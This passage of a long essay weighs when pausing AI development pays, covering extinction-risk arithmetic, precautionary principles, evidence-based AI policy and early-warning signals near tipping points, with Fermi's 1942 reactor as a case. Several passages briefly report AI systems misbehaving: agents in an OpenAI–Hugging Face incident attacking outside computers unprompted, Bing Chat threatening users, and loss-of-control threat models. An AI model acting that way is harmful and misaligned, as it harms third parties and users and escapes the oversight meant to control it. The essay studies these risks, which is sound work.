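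Most deaths don't threaten humanity as a whole, so this cost looks smaller to someone concerned only with its survival. Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk from AI each year. It is then best to launch when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%. If the other dangers carry a 1% chance each year, that figure rises to about 9%. More advanced AI could also make some of these dangers worse, and people can use existing models to build defences during a pause.

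A pause could also make AI advance faster once it ends. If companies keep adding computing power while they wait, they can resume with more of it than they had when they stopped. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended.

A pause can still lower total risk when faster progress follows it. In the *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* model, a laboratory that pauses spends more time at its present level but less at the later, more dangerous ones. A pause that begins before about month 13 of the takeoff lowers the total risk, while a later one raises it. This result assumes that the danger of each step rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises faster than that, catching up could add risk even after an early pause.

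This seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to pause late. In this model, a laboratory runs some risk every month it holds a powerful system, whereas in Bostrom's analysis the risk comes only at launch. The better advice therefore depends largely on whether people can study the system without letting it do harm. A government could also limit the burst of progress by restricting computing power during the pause or by relaxing a speed cap gradually, as the adaptive limits described earlier would allow.

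A pause by one laboratory could also let a less careful rival take the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader with a rival six months behind, and assumes, rather than shows, that the rival would need 12 months to catch up if the leader paused. Catching up takes longer than six months because the rival advances partly by picking up the leader's discoveries, and has fewer left to pick up as the gap closes. Bostrom thinks the actual lead is a few months and that it is unclear who holds it.

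How bad it is to lose the lead depends on how risky the rival is. Suppose a pause would halve the leader's risk from 20% to 10%, but might let a rival with a 40% risk get there first. The pause still lowers the overall risk if the rival's chance of getting there first is less than one in three. If the rival's risk is also 20%, the pause can't raise the overall risk above 20%, even if the leader loses the lead. International coordination could reduce the danger of losing the lead by making the rival pause as well.

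### When another year of delay pays

Another year of delay is worthwhile while

fall in the risk per year > yearly cost of delay / value at stake

In Bostrom's model without discounting, this becomes

fall in the risk per year > m₀(1 − p) − m₁

Here p is the current risk of launching, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before the launch and after a successful one. For someone with 40 years left, m₀ is 2.5%. If the risk is 20%, a year's delay gives her a 2.5% chance of missing an 80% chance of 1,400 more years, which lowers her life expectancy by 28 years. She also lives through most of the year she spends waiting, so the net loss is about 27 years. Dividing that by 1,400 gives 1.9%, so the delay has to cut the risk by at least 1.9 percentage points a year to make up for this loss.

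Suppose a year's pause would lower the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18.5%. Whether that reduction justifies the pause depends on whose interests count.

| Whose interests count | Fall needed, in percentage points | Is the pause worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| People with 10 years left | 7.9 | No |
| People with 40 years left | 1.9 | No |
| People with 60 years left | 1.3 | Yes |
| People with 40 years left, and one future generation of the same size | 1.0 | Yes |
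| Future generations only, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.08 | Yes |

The future generation in the fourth row would have the same long lives, and the delay does not harm it. Including that generation almost halves the fall needed, which is enough to make the pause worthwhile for the average person. Barnett thinks an AI civilisation could be worth far more or far less than a human one. If it were worth the same, the fourth row would return to 1.9 and the pause would no longer be worthwhile.

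The fall in risk in the table has to include every effect of the pause. If safety work cuts the leader's risk by 3 points but the chance of a less careful rival winning adds 2, the fall is only 1 point. Nobody can yet measure the risk from AI precisely enough to tell 1 point from 2. So someone who counts only people now alive can't be sure whether such a pause is worthwhile, but someone who counts many future generations needs only good reason to think it lowers the risk at all.

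## What the precautionary principle recommends

All the comparisons so far require a probability that the threshold is within reach, and many people doubt that anyone can defend such a probability for AI. The precautionary principle, often shortened to "better safe than sorry", is a family of rules for serious threats whose likelihood scientists can't yet establish. Different versions recommend quite different actions for a laboratory.

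### Three versions of the principle

The mildest version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, if an activity could do grave or permanent harm to the environment, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to delay cost-effective protection. This rules out only one argument. Applied to AI, it would mean that an official could still reject a pause because it costs too much or wouldn't work, but not because nobody has proved that there is a threshold.

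A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on it at the Wingspread Conference in 1998. The 2023 open letter's demand for systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" is an example of this version.

Nobody can prove safety with certainty, so how much such a rule restrains people depends on the standard of proof. In the earlier example, a clean result from the instant test with a 90% detection rate lowered the laboratory's risk from 10% to 1.4%. That would satisfy a regulator who accepts a 2% risk but not one who requires 1% or less. A second clean result, from an equally good test whose errors are independent, would lower the risk to about 0.17%.

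Some AI companies have already applied a rule like this to themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers couldn't rule out in 2025 that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. They added extra safeguards when they released the models, without waiting for proof of danger.

The third version applies when people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Under this version, they should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin.

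| Option | Lack of proof is no excuse | The developer must prove safety | Avoid the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance without testing | Allows it if restraint would cost too much | Forbids it | Rejects it |
| Advance while testing | Allows it on the same terms | Forbids it, since the proof would come too late | Rejects it |
| Stop and test | Favours it if the test is cost-effective | Requires it before any further step | Allows the test, but no advance unless the test never misses |
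| Advance at a capped speed | Favours it if the cap is cost-effective | Forbids it | Rejects it, since the worst outcome is the same |
| Stay put | Favours it only if it is cost-effective | Allows it | Chooses it, provided that it is safe |

Under maximin, a test that misses even one crossing in a thousand is worthless. A laboratory that advances after a clean result could still lose 20, whereas staying put guarantees 0, so the laboratory should stay put whatever the test shows.

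Minimax regret, a less extreme rule, picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows how the two rules can conflict, using the example of a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would harm animals that drink the water. The lake might also recover without treatment or die despite it.

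| Choice | Only treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12 and the treatment's is −17. Minimax regret recommends the treatment, which falls short of the best choice by at most 5, while doing nothing could fall short by 7. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he prefers maximin. The economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

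Minimax regret can also be applied when the test is imperfect. If the laboratory stays put and the step is safe, its regret is 1. If it relies on the 90% test and the threshold lies within the step, it wrongly advances one time in ten, for an average regret of 2. It should therefore stay put. With a detection rate above 95%, the average regret would be below 1, and the laboratory should test and advance if the result is clean. This calculation requires the test's error rates, which researchers might be able to measure, but not a probability for the threshold's location.

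### Whether the principle forbids everything

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because it forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between. Advancing AI might cross a catastrophic threshold, but stopping might leave people to die of diseases that AI could have cured, or give the lead to a less careful rival. If the possibility of harm is enough to forbid a step, the principle forbids all five options.

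In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson made a similar argument about catastrophes. If the bare possibility of a catastrophe justifies a precaution, the bare possibility that the precaution itself leads to a catastrophe counts equally against it. He points out that, for all anyone knows, God severely punishes people who choose their beliefs to avoid future harm instead of following the evidence. A critic of an AI treaty could more plausibly suggest that it might lead to a war over secret data centres.

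The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein's argument assumes that every risk triggers the principle and that acting and not acting are about equally risky. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and in many past cases one choice was far more harmful than the other. This reply is less convincing for AI than for a toxic chemical. If Bostrom is right that superintelligence could prevent most deaths, a long halt would also be a severe threat.

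The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a better approach, in which people specify the harm they want to avoid, the evidence that triggers a precaution, and the precaution itself. The precaution must be consistent, meaning that the same rule doesn't also forbid it, and efficient, meaning that it is the least burdensome of the consistent precautions. People specify the harm first, then look for the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

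If the harm is human extinction and any imaginable mechanism counts as evidence, the precautionary principle forbids both advancing AI and pausing it, as Manson feared. A stricter version counts a mechanism only if researchers have observed at least part of it. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked outside computers unprompted, arguably shows part of a path to losing control of AI. Nobody has observed anything comparable linking a six-month pause to extinction, so the stricter version can recommend the pause without also forbidding it.

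A halt of several decades might fail the same test, because people could face an engineered pandemic without the AI that would have stopped it. The result also depends on which harm the test is applied to. If that harm is millions of avoidable deaths instead of extinction, even a halt of a few years could fail.

Sunstein considers the Rio version consistent but trivial, because everyone already accepts that action doesn't require absolute proof. Steel disagrees, arguing that it excludes decision rules under which uncertainty leads to endless delay. The AI debate supports Steel. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes members of Congress who opposed a California AI safety bill partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill, likewise wanted an approach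 based on empirical evidence. They treated missing evidence as a reason to wait, though they may have been right about the bill.

### Whether it conflicts with rational choice

Martin Peterson, another philosopher, published a formal objection in 2006, which Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, explains and disputes. Peterson begins with a rule that he thinks any supporter of precaution should accept. If two acts could lead to equally bad disasters, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, people should prefer the other, as long as the risk isn't negligible. He proves that this rule contradicts three conditions taken together:

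- Total order: a person can rank any two acts, and the rankings never go in a circle.
- Dominance: if one act does at least as well as another whatever happens, she doesn't prefer the other.
- The Archimedean condition: if her chance of a good outcome shifts towards a less good one, some reduction in the chance of disaster exactly makes up for it.

His proof doesn't need numbers, but they make the conflict easier to see. Suppose a large step in AI carries a 10% risk of disaster and a small step brings less benefit. By the Archimedean condition, there is some lower risk, say 6%, at which the two steps are equally good. Under the precautionary rule, people must still prefer the small step, which is inconsistent with judging the two equally good.

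Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic but rejects the premises. The theorem applies only when people can list every possible outcome, but many supporters of the principle think precaution matters most when they can't, as when chlorofluorocarbons unexpectedly damaged the ozone layer. He also objects that Peterson's rule compares only the most likely disaster from each act. The rule would therefore rank an act with three separate 5% risks as safer than an act with a single 6% risk. Peterson (2017) defended his argument in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, but Boyer-Kassem maintained his objections.

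Boyer-Kassem's strongest objection is to the Archimedean condition. It requires an exchange rate between disasters and ordinary benefits, but many supporters of precaution think that no benefit can make up for some disasters. Jones's figures for acceptable extinction risk are exchange rates of this kind, so anyone who relies on them can't also hold the strict precautionary rule. People who refuse every exchange rate avoid the contradiction, but what they recommend then depends heavily on which risks they call negligible. With a cutoff of 1%, they may ignore a 0.9% risk of extinction, but with a cutoff of 0.5%, they have to avoid the same risk whatever the benefit.

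### Testing Gardiner's conditions on AI

Maximin is unreasonable as a general rule. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin favors the first because its worst outcome is better, even if the 15 is almost certain. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions he adapted from John Rawls. An unknown AI threshold meets some of these conditions much better than others.

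**Nobody has reliable probabilities.** AI comes close to meeting this condition. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI is meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a reason not to act on speculative estimates. Under Gardiner's rule, the lack of reliable probabilities would instead be part of the case for avoiding the worst outcome. The condition is harder to meet for biological misuse, where researchers can at least measure how much a model helps a novice.

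**People care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum.** This is probably the hardest condition to meet in the case of AI. In Jones's model with a risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth justified only a 7.1% risk of extinction, so a comfortable and healthy person might care little about further gains. But adding a halved death rate to the benefits raised the justified risk to 30.4%, and someone with a disease that AI might cure would care a great deal about them. The condition is easier to meet for a six-month pause than for a permanent halt, because most of the gains would still come.

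**The rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes.** Extinction and permanent loss of control meet this condition on most views. But the option maximin chooses must also guarantee an acceptable minimum. A laboratory that stops alone can't guarantee one, since a rival might cross the threshold anyway. The worst outcome is then equally bad whether the laboratory stops or advances, so maximin gives it no reason to stop. An agreement that held every laboratory at a safe level would guarantee an acceptable minimum.

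The precautionary principle requires that the threat be realistic. Hopster, who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, says that its supporters and critics all seem to accept this requirement. Biological misuse probably meets it, given the risks that developers couldn't rule out in 2025. Loss of control is more disputed. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time couldn't escape human control but were improving in relevant abilities. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident makes the threat more credible but doesn't show how near the threshold is.

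Gardiner's rule supports a short, coordinated pause much better than a long or unilateral one. *There is no core to precaution* challenges his claim that one rule can capture our intuitions about precaution, and proposes a collection of practices from navigation instead. A collection of practices fits AI fairly well, since people can slow down, test and prepare for accidents at the same time.

### Precaution without a special principle

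Some economists think ordinary decision theory can justify precaution. In 2003 Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich assumed that research will gradually reduce scientific uncertainty, and asked how much people should do in the meantime. Their answer relies on the irreversibility effect. Their earlier work with Bruno Jullien showed that the prospect of learning can also favour less restraint, so the right amount of precaution depends on the circumstances.

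This approach avoids Sunstein's paralysis because the risks of advancing and the risks of waiting enter the same calculation. It is also consistent with the Archimedean condition. But using it requires a prior for the threshold's location and some idea of what research is likely to find.

Suppose the laboratory knows only that its chance of crossing the threshold is between 1% and 30%. In the earlier example with a slow test, it should advance without testing at 1% and stay put at 30%. Stopping to test adds nothing at either end, but near 5% it beats every choice without a test by about 0.36. From the range alone, the laboratory can't work out what to do, or even what the test is worth.

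One response is to be pessimistic. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for this. People may be averse to ambiguity, so when they lack a precise probability, they act as if it were unfavourable. Or they may be averse to risk, and give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities.

The distinction between ambiguity aversion and risk aversion affects the value of research. An ambiguity-averse laboratory with a range of 1% to 30% would act as if the risk were 30% and stay put. If research narrowed the range to between 1% and 5%, the same laboratory would stop and test. Better evidence can therefore make it less cautious, even if nobody agrees on a single number. A risk-averse laboratory may remain cautious even if it knows the probabilities exactly.

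### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments face much the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious harm. The dilemma is particularly difficult for AI because the best systems improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Companies also keep much of the relevant evidence to themselves.

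*A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that policymakers should hold evidence of risk to a high standard before adopting "highly committal" policies. Bommasani and his co-authors worry that major laws could do more harm than good if lawmakers don't understand the risks. In effect, they put the burden of proof on the regulator, whereas the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle would put it on the developer.

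Casper and colleagues answer that existing evidence is biased, so a high standard of evidence will lead governments to neglect some risks. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, but Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also find it easier to measure a model's performance on a standard test than its effects on society. And some disasters follow a long period of success, as when the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded after nine successful launches.

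They add that companies, including tobacco companies, have often demanded more evidence to delay regulation, and that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that it didn't disclose. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute it. Companies can also have a reason to publicise dangers if they expect strict rules to hurt their rivals more than themselves, which is roughly what David Sacks alleges about Anthropic.

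Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence and usually cost much less.

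They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering advanced models, assessing risks internally and through independent experts, documenting shutdown procedures, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025, they judged that the European Union fully met nine of these goals and the United States only one. California has since passed a law, SB 53, that requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to judge how such laws affect the risks.

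Casper and colleagues also explain why voluntary disclosure may not be enough. Lawyers sometimes advise companies not to write down possible risks, because an engineer's email about a design fault could help the other side in a lawsuit. A company that is free to proceed until somebody else proves harm may therefore prefer not to look for risks. If the law requires every developer to document them, staying silent is no longer legally safer.

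Critics might object that these rules would burden developers or lead to stricter ones later. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to take some of the most demanding steps on the list. Policymakers would adopt stricter rules only if they found the new information persuasive. This answers the fear of overreach well, though small developers could still find the paperwork expensive.

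By 2025 Bommasani's position had moved closer to theirs. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) introduces an article in *Science* that he wrote with 19 others. They acknowledge that industries have used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and they want governments to speed up the production of evidence. Their proposals include incentives to test models before release, mandatory disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

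The two groups still disagree about which developers the rules should cover. Casper and colleagues are willing to use a model's cost or computing power as a cutoff for process rules, since a badly placed cutoff would mainly cause some unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani and his co-authors warn against relying entirely on such measures. But both groups would require developers to reveal more about their systems before anyone has proved those systems dangerous. The Rio version of the principle would support the same requirement if its reasoning applied to AI.

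The proposals that both groups share would not make a developer wait for a reassuring result. A company could publish its tests, report every incident on time and still cross the threshold, because it continued development while testing. A government that wanted companies to stop and test would have to add a requirement to do so and decide which results would let them continue.

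## How a system can show that it is close to a threshold

A rule that makes companies stop and test is useful only if something measurable changes before they reach the threshold. In the earlier example of the smelling lake, we assumed that the town had such a proximity signal. In real systems, people can get one in two ways. Many stable states recover more and more slowly from disturbances as they get closer to disappearing, and occasionally, as with a nuclear reactor, people understand the mechanism well enough to calculate where the threshold is.

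### A ball in a flattening valley

The system can be compared to a ball in a valley filled with syrup. Small random knocks keep pushing the ball away from the lowest point, and it creeps back down the slope without rolling past the bottom. If the valley slowly flattens, the slope weakens and the ball takes longer to return. New knocks then arrive before it has recovered from the old ones, so their effects add up and the ball moves further from the bottom. Once the valley has gone, the ball rolls away.

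Near the bottom, the ball's distance x from the lowest point follows

dx/dt = −λx + random knocks of strength σ

After a single knock, the ball's distance from its resting point shrinks in proportion to exp(−λt), where λ is the recovery rate. The ball therefore covers about 63% of the initial distance back in a time of 1/λ, called the return time.

If an observer measures the ball's position at intervals of Δt, a fraction exp(−λΔt) of any displacement survives from one measurement to the next. That fraction is also the correlation between successive measurements, or autocorrelation. The variance, V, is the average squared distance from the bottom. Recovery removes 2λV of it per unit of time and the knocks add σ², so it settles where the two are equal:

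- return time = 1/λ
- autocorrelation = exp(−λΔt)
- variance = σ²/(2λ)

Suppose the observer takes one measurement per unit of time and λ falls from 1 to 0.1. The return time rises from 1 to 10, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90, and the variance grows tenfold. The observer can therefore tell from these measurements alone that the valley is flattening. Physicists call the slower return critical slowing down, and first found it in magnets. Statistics used to predict a transition in this way, such as rising variance, are called early-warning signals.

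The lake equation from the opening section shows how late the signal can come. If the loss rate is 1, z is 2, the exponent α is 5 and the lake bed can release up to 2 units, the clear state disappears when the inflow reaches about 1.12.

| Inflow | Recovery rate | Autocorrelation | Variance compared with no inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 1.0 times |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 1.3 times |
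| 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 1.7 times |
| 1.1 | 0.23 | 0.79 | 4.3 times |

Almost nothing changes in the first half of the approach, and most of the rise in variance comes in the last tenth. If the lake bed's release switches on very abruptly, as in the first version of the example, the recovery rate stays at 1 until the stock is almost at the threshold, so there is almost no warning.

### What the signal requires

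Critical slowing down gives a usable warning only under certain conditions:

- The system has a stable state to return to. A quantity that simply keeps growing has no resting point, so it has no return time either.
- The driver, meaning the condition that pushes the system towards the threshold, changes much more slowly than the system recovers.
- Small random disturbances keep moving the system. Without them there is nothing to measure, and large ones may tip it.
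- Somebody measures the right variable often enough.

Measuring often enough gets harder as the threshold approaches. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reports a rule of thumb that each estimate of variance or autocorrelation needs at least 30 to 50 observations. But successive observations resemble each other more as recovery slows, so each one adds less information. Fifty measurements give as much information about the variance as 38 independent ones when the recovery rate λ is 1, but only as much as about 5 when λ is 0.1.

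When the driver changes quickly, a warning leaves even less time to act. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals for critical transitions*, heated a wire mesh inside a metre-long tube. When they raised the power slowly, the air in the tube broke into violent oscillation at about 600 watts. When they raised it faster, the warning came closer to the oscillation, and they concluded that at very fast rates there might be no time to act. The oscillation also started late, and in one fast run it set in only when the power was about 470 watts past the threshold. Among the warning signs, autocorrelation rose well before the oscillation, but variance rose only at about the same time.

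The right variable to measure is often hard to identify. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) studies systems with many dimensions, in which one direction is losing stability while the others remain stable. An instrument usually measures a mixture of these directions. The variance of the mixture still grows without limit at the threshold, but the stable directions can hide the growth until very late.

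Their formulas can be used to calculate how late the warning would come. Suppose the driver starts half a unit from the threshold, the stable part has a recovery rate of 1, and an alarm sounds when the total variance is 50% above its starting level. If the noise from the stable part is a tenth as strong as that from the part about to tip, the alarm sounds when the driver has covered 56% of the distance. If the two are equally strong, it sounds at 79%. If the stable part is ten times as noisy, it sounds at 99.98%, by which time a random disturbance would probably have tipped the system already. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen therefore warn against treating the lack of a clear signal as evidence that the threshold is far away.

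Even a variable that seems closely related to the danger may give no warning. If the ball has momentum, the variance of its position grows near the threshold but the variance of its speed doesn't. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes a model of a predator and a population of juveniles and adults. The warning signal appeared only in the number of juveniles, and only when the random disturbances affected juveniles alone.

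### Three ways to tip

The flattening valley represents tipping caused by a slowly changing driver, called bifurcation-induced tipping. As the driver changes, the bottom of the valley and the rim beside it move together until they merge and disappear. The slope that returns the ball to the bottom gradually flattens to nothing, so the ball should return more slowly before the system tips.

A ball can also leave a valley that hasn't changed, if one large knock or an unlucky run of small ones carries it over the rim. Its recovery doesn't slow beforehand, because the recovery rate depends on the slope near the bottom, which stays the same. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes give the example of a forest lost to a single huge fire. Researchers might estimate how likely such a shock is, but they can't use the forest's earlier fluctuations to predict when one is coming.

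Tipping can also happen because conditions change too fast. If the whole valley slides sideways slowly, the ball follows, but if it slides quickly, the ball falls behind until the rim passes underneath it. The valley's sides stay equally steep throughout. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* with a simple model of the Earth's temperature, in which conditions move between the same two end points at different speeds. At a speed of 0.16 the temperature keeps up with its stable value, and at 0.18 it breaks away.

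In that case the threshold is a speed, and a speed cap prevents the disaster even if nobody learns anything from the extra time. This is an exception to the earlier result that going slowly doesn't reduce the risk when survival is the only evidence.

Slow drivers and chance shocks often act together, because a driver that makes the valley shallower also makes it easier for a shock to push the system out. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, show that the two dangers grow at very different rates. In their basic example, the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold, while the height of the barrier that a shock must overcome is proportional to that distance to the power of 1.5.

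If the distance to the threshold halves, the variance rises by only about 41%, while the barrier loses 65% of its height. The average wait before a chance escape depends exponentially on the height of the barrier relative to the noise. If the exponent starts at 10, halving the distance makes the wait about 450 times shorter. Risk can therefore increase greatly while variance rises only modestly, and people who wait for a clearer signal may not get one.

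### Signals that mislead

Systems also slow down before harmless changes. If the lake bed in the earlier table can release only 1 unit instead of 2, the lake never tips. It gets murkier smoothly as the inflow rises, and clears again if the town reduces the inflow. But its recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.35 along the way, and its variance nearly triples. A town that watched only these statistics could easily mistake this lake for one about to tip.

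Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning of critical transitions*, try to tell gradual transitions from abrupt ones in advance. Near the kind of transition they study, a disturbance u changes as

du/dt = μu + su³

μ is negative before the threshold and rises to zero as the system approaches it. After the crossing, the second term holds the system close to its old state if s is negative, making the change gradual, but drives it away if s is positive, causing a jump.

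The usual signals depend on μ, so researchers can't use them to distinguish the two cases. They have to estimate s instead, but small disturbances contain little information about it, since u³ is only 0.001 when u is 0.1. In simulations, Sanders and colleagues identified the type of transition more reliably with longer records, stronger noise and a shorter distance to the threshold. Under these conditions, a system of the abrupt kind is also most likely to tip by chance before researchers finish measuring.

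The signal can appear when no transition of any kind is near. If the random knocks get stronger, the variance rises even though the valley hasn't changed. A more variable climate could do this to an ecosystem, and replacing an instrument can also distort the record. Checking the autocorrelation helps in the simplest case, where it doesn't depend on the strength of the knocks. But autocorrelation can also rise if the knocks become more persistent, for example if dry years start to come in runs.

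Chekroun and Lucarini analyse a more extreme false alarm. In their example, the parts of the system interact so that a disturbance grows for a while before it dies away. As this amplification gets stronger, the variance rises about a thousandfold and the autocorrelation reaches 0.9997, although the recovery rates never change. They propose a check that multiplies the slowest recovery rate by the variance and divides the product by half the rate at which the random knocks add variance. For the ball in the valley, this gives exactly 1. A value above 1 means that amplification is contributing to the signal, but researchers need a good estimate of the true recovery rate to calculate it.

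Variance can even fall as a system nears a threshold. If the valley gets narrower and steeper as its rim comes closer, the ball returns faster and its position varies less. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite a population model in which this happens. Boettiger and colleagues describe another, in which variance falls and autocorrelation rises before the population collapses. Someone who looked only for rising variance would be reassured as either population approached collapse.

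Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest a more direct test, disturbing the system slightly and timing its recovery. This avoids mistaking stronger disturbances for slower recovery, but it requires knowing that a small disturbance is safe and which variable to time. Even without considering how often these signals have worked outside models, the theory gives good reason not to rely on them in an unfamiliar system.

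### Bringing a reactor to criticality

A nuclear reactor gives a much better signal of how close it is to a threshold because physicists know how it works. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Let k be the number of neutrons produced for each neutron lost. If k is below 1, each chain of fissions dies out. If k is 1, the reaction sustains itself, which is called criticality. If k is above 1, the reaction grows.

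A reactor below criticality still contains some neutrons, because a small source keeps supplying them. Suppose the source adds 100 neutrons per generation and k is 0.6. The reactor then holds those 100, plus 60 descended from the previous generation's source neutrons, 36 from the generation before that, and so on, for a total of 250. The multiplication, M, is the total divided by what the source supplies:

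M = 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

M is 10 when k is 0.90, 20 when k is 0.95 and 100 when k is 0.99. (The AI improvement loop in the opening section, with r at 0.9, has the same sum.) M has no upper limit, so an operator has no clear value to watch for. But 1/M equals 1 − k, which falls from 0.10 to 0.05 to 0.01 and reaches zero exactly at criticality. She can plot 1/M as she goes and extend the line to zero. She doesn't need to know the strength of the source, because she can instead plot the starting neutron count divided by the present count.

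In an example from the Department of Energy's training handbook *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993), an operator withdraws a neutron-absorbing control rod two inches at a time. The neutron count rises from 50 per second to 55, 67, 86, 120, 192 and finally 500, with the rod 12 inches out. Plotting the inverse of the count against the rod's position and extending the line to zero puts criticality at about 13 inches.

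The first two readings alone would have put the critical rod position at 22 inches. Each later pair of neighbouring readings puts it between 13.0 and 13.3 inches. An operator who trusted the first estimate and pulled the rod out to 20 inches without stopping would have gone far past criticality. Even with a signal this good, operators have to move the rod in small steps and take a new reading after each one.

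She also has to wait after each step for the count to settle. An excess of neutrons is multiplied by k in each generation, so it takes about 7 generations to halve when k is 0.90 and about 69 when k is 0.99. This is critical slowing down again, with k in place of exp(−λΔt). According to the handbook, settling usually takes one or two minutes, but longer close to criticality.

### Fermi's procedure in 1942

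Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. The physicists had already built thirty experimental piles too small to sustain a reaction, according to the Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* explains that as the full pile grew, they measured its neutrons and plotted a quantity that would fall to zero at the critical layer. The pile reached critical size at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. If the team had built to the estimated height without measuring, it could have passed the threshold without knowing.

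On the morning of 2 December, with the other control rods out, Fermi had George Weil pull the last one partly out of the pile. The neutron count rose. Fermi predicted where it would level off, and within a few minutes it did. Weil then pulled the rod out further, usually by six inches or a foot at a time, and Fermi predicted the new level each time. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi had him pull it out another foot and said that this time the count would keep rising. It did, and after 28 minutes Fermi had the reaction stopped.

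Measuring while advancing was reasonably safe here partly because the team could check the theory's predictions at every step. If the neutron count had levelled off at a different value than predicted, Fermi would have learned that his calculations were wrong while k was still below 1. The count also gave the team a continuous signal that grew stronger as k approached 1, when they most needed it, and the small steps left them time to read it.

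The team could also shut the reaction down quickly. Besides Weil's rod and the automatic one, they had a weighted emergency rod on a rope, and a man stood by to cut the rope with an axe. Three others stood above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium solution that would absorb neutrons. Smyth notes that any one of the pile's cadmium strips was enough to stop the reaction. A lake that has tipped can't be restored this quickly.

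Fermi intended to cross the threshold, and crossing it was not itself a disaster. He raised k to only about 1.0006. In uranium-235, about 0.65% of the neutrons emerge late, some of them after most of a minute, and the reaction grows slowly as long as it depends on them. With the rod one centimetre beyond the critical position, the intensity took about four hours to double. The dangerous point was nearer 1.0065, where the reaction no longer needs the late neutrons and its power can rise many times over in less than a second. The slow growth between these two thresholds therefore gave the physicists a second warning.

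Even so, the pile had no radiation shielding or cooling system. The Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* quotes official historians who called it a "gamble" to run a possibly catastrophic experiment in such a densely populated area. Fermi had persuaded Arthur Compton, who led the project, that his calculations ruled out a runaway reaction. The thirty smaller piles, none of which could have run away, had given Fermi good evidence for those calculations.

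## How well early-warning signals have performed

Nobody understands a lake or an ocean current as well as Fermi understood his pile, so ecologists and climate scientists have mostly looked for statistical signs that a system is recovering more slowly from disturbances. These signs appeared clearly in a controlled experiment, but they have been much less reliable in field records, where researchers have fewer measurements and don't know which systems are about to tip.

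### Adding predators to a lake

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011, *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*) deliberately pushed a whole lake's food web from one state to another and left a nearby lake alone for comparison. Both lakes are in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, according to Seekell (2023), who worked on the experiment for his dissertation.

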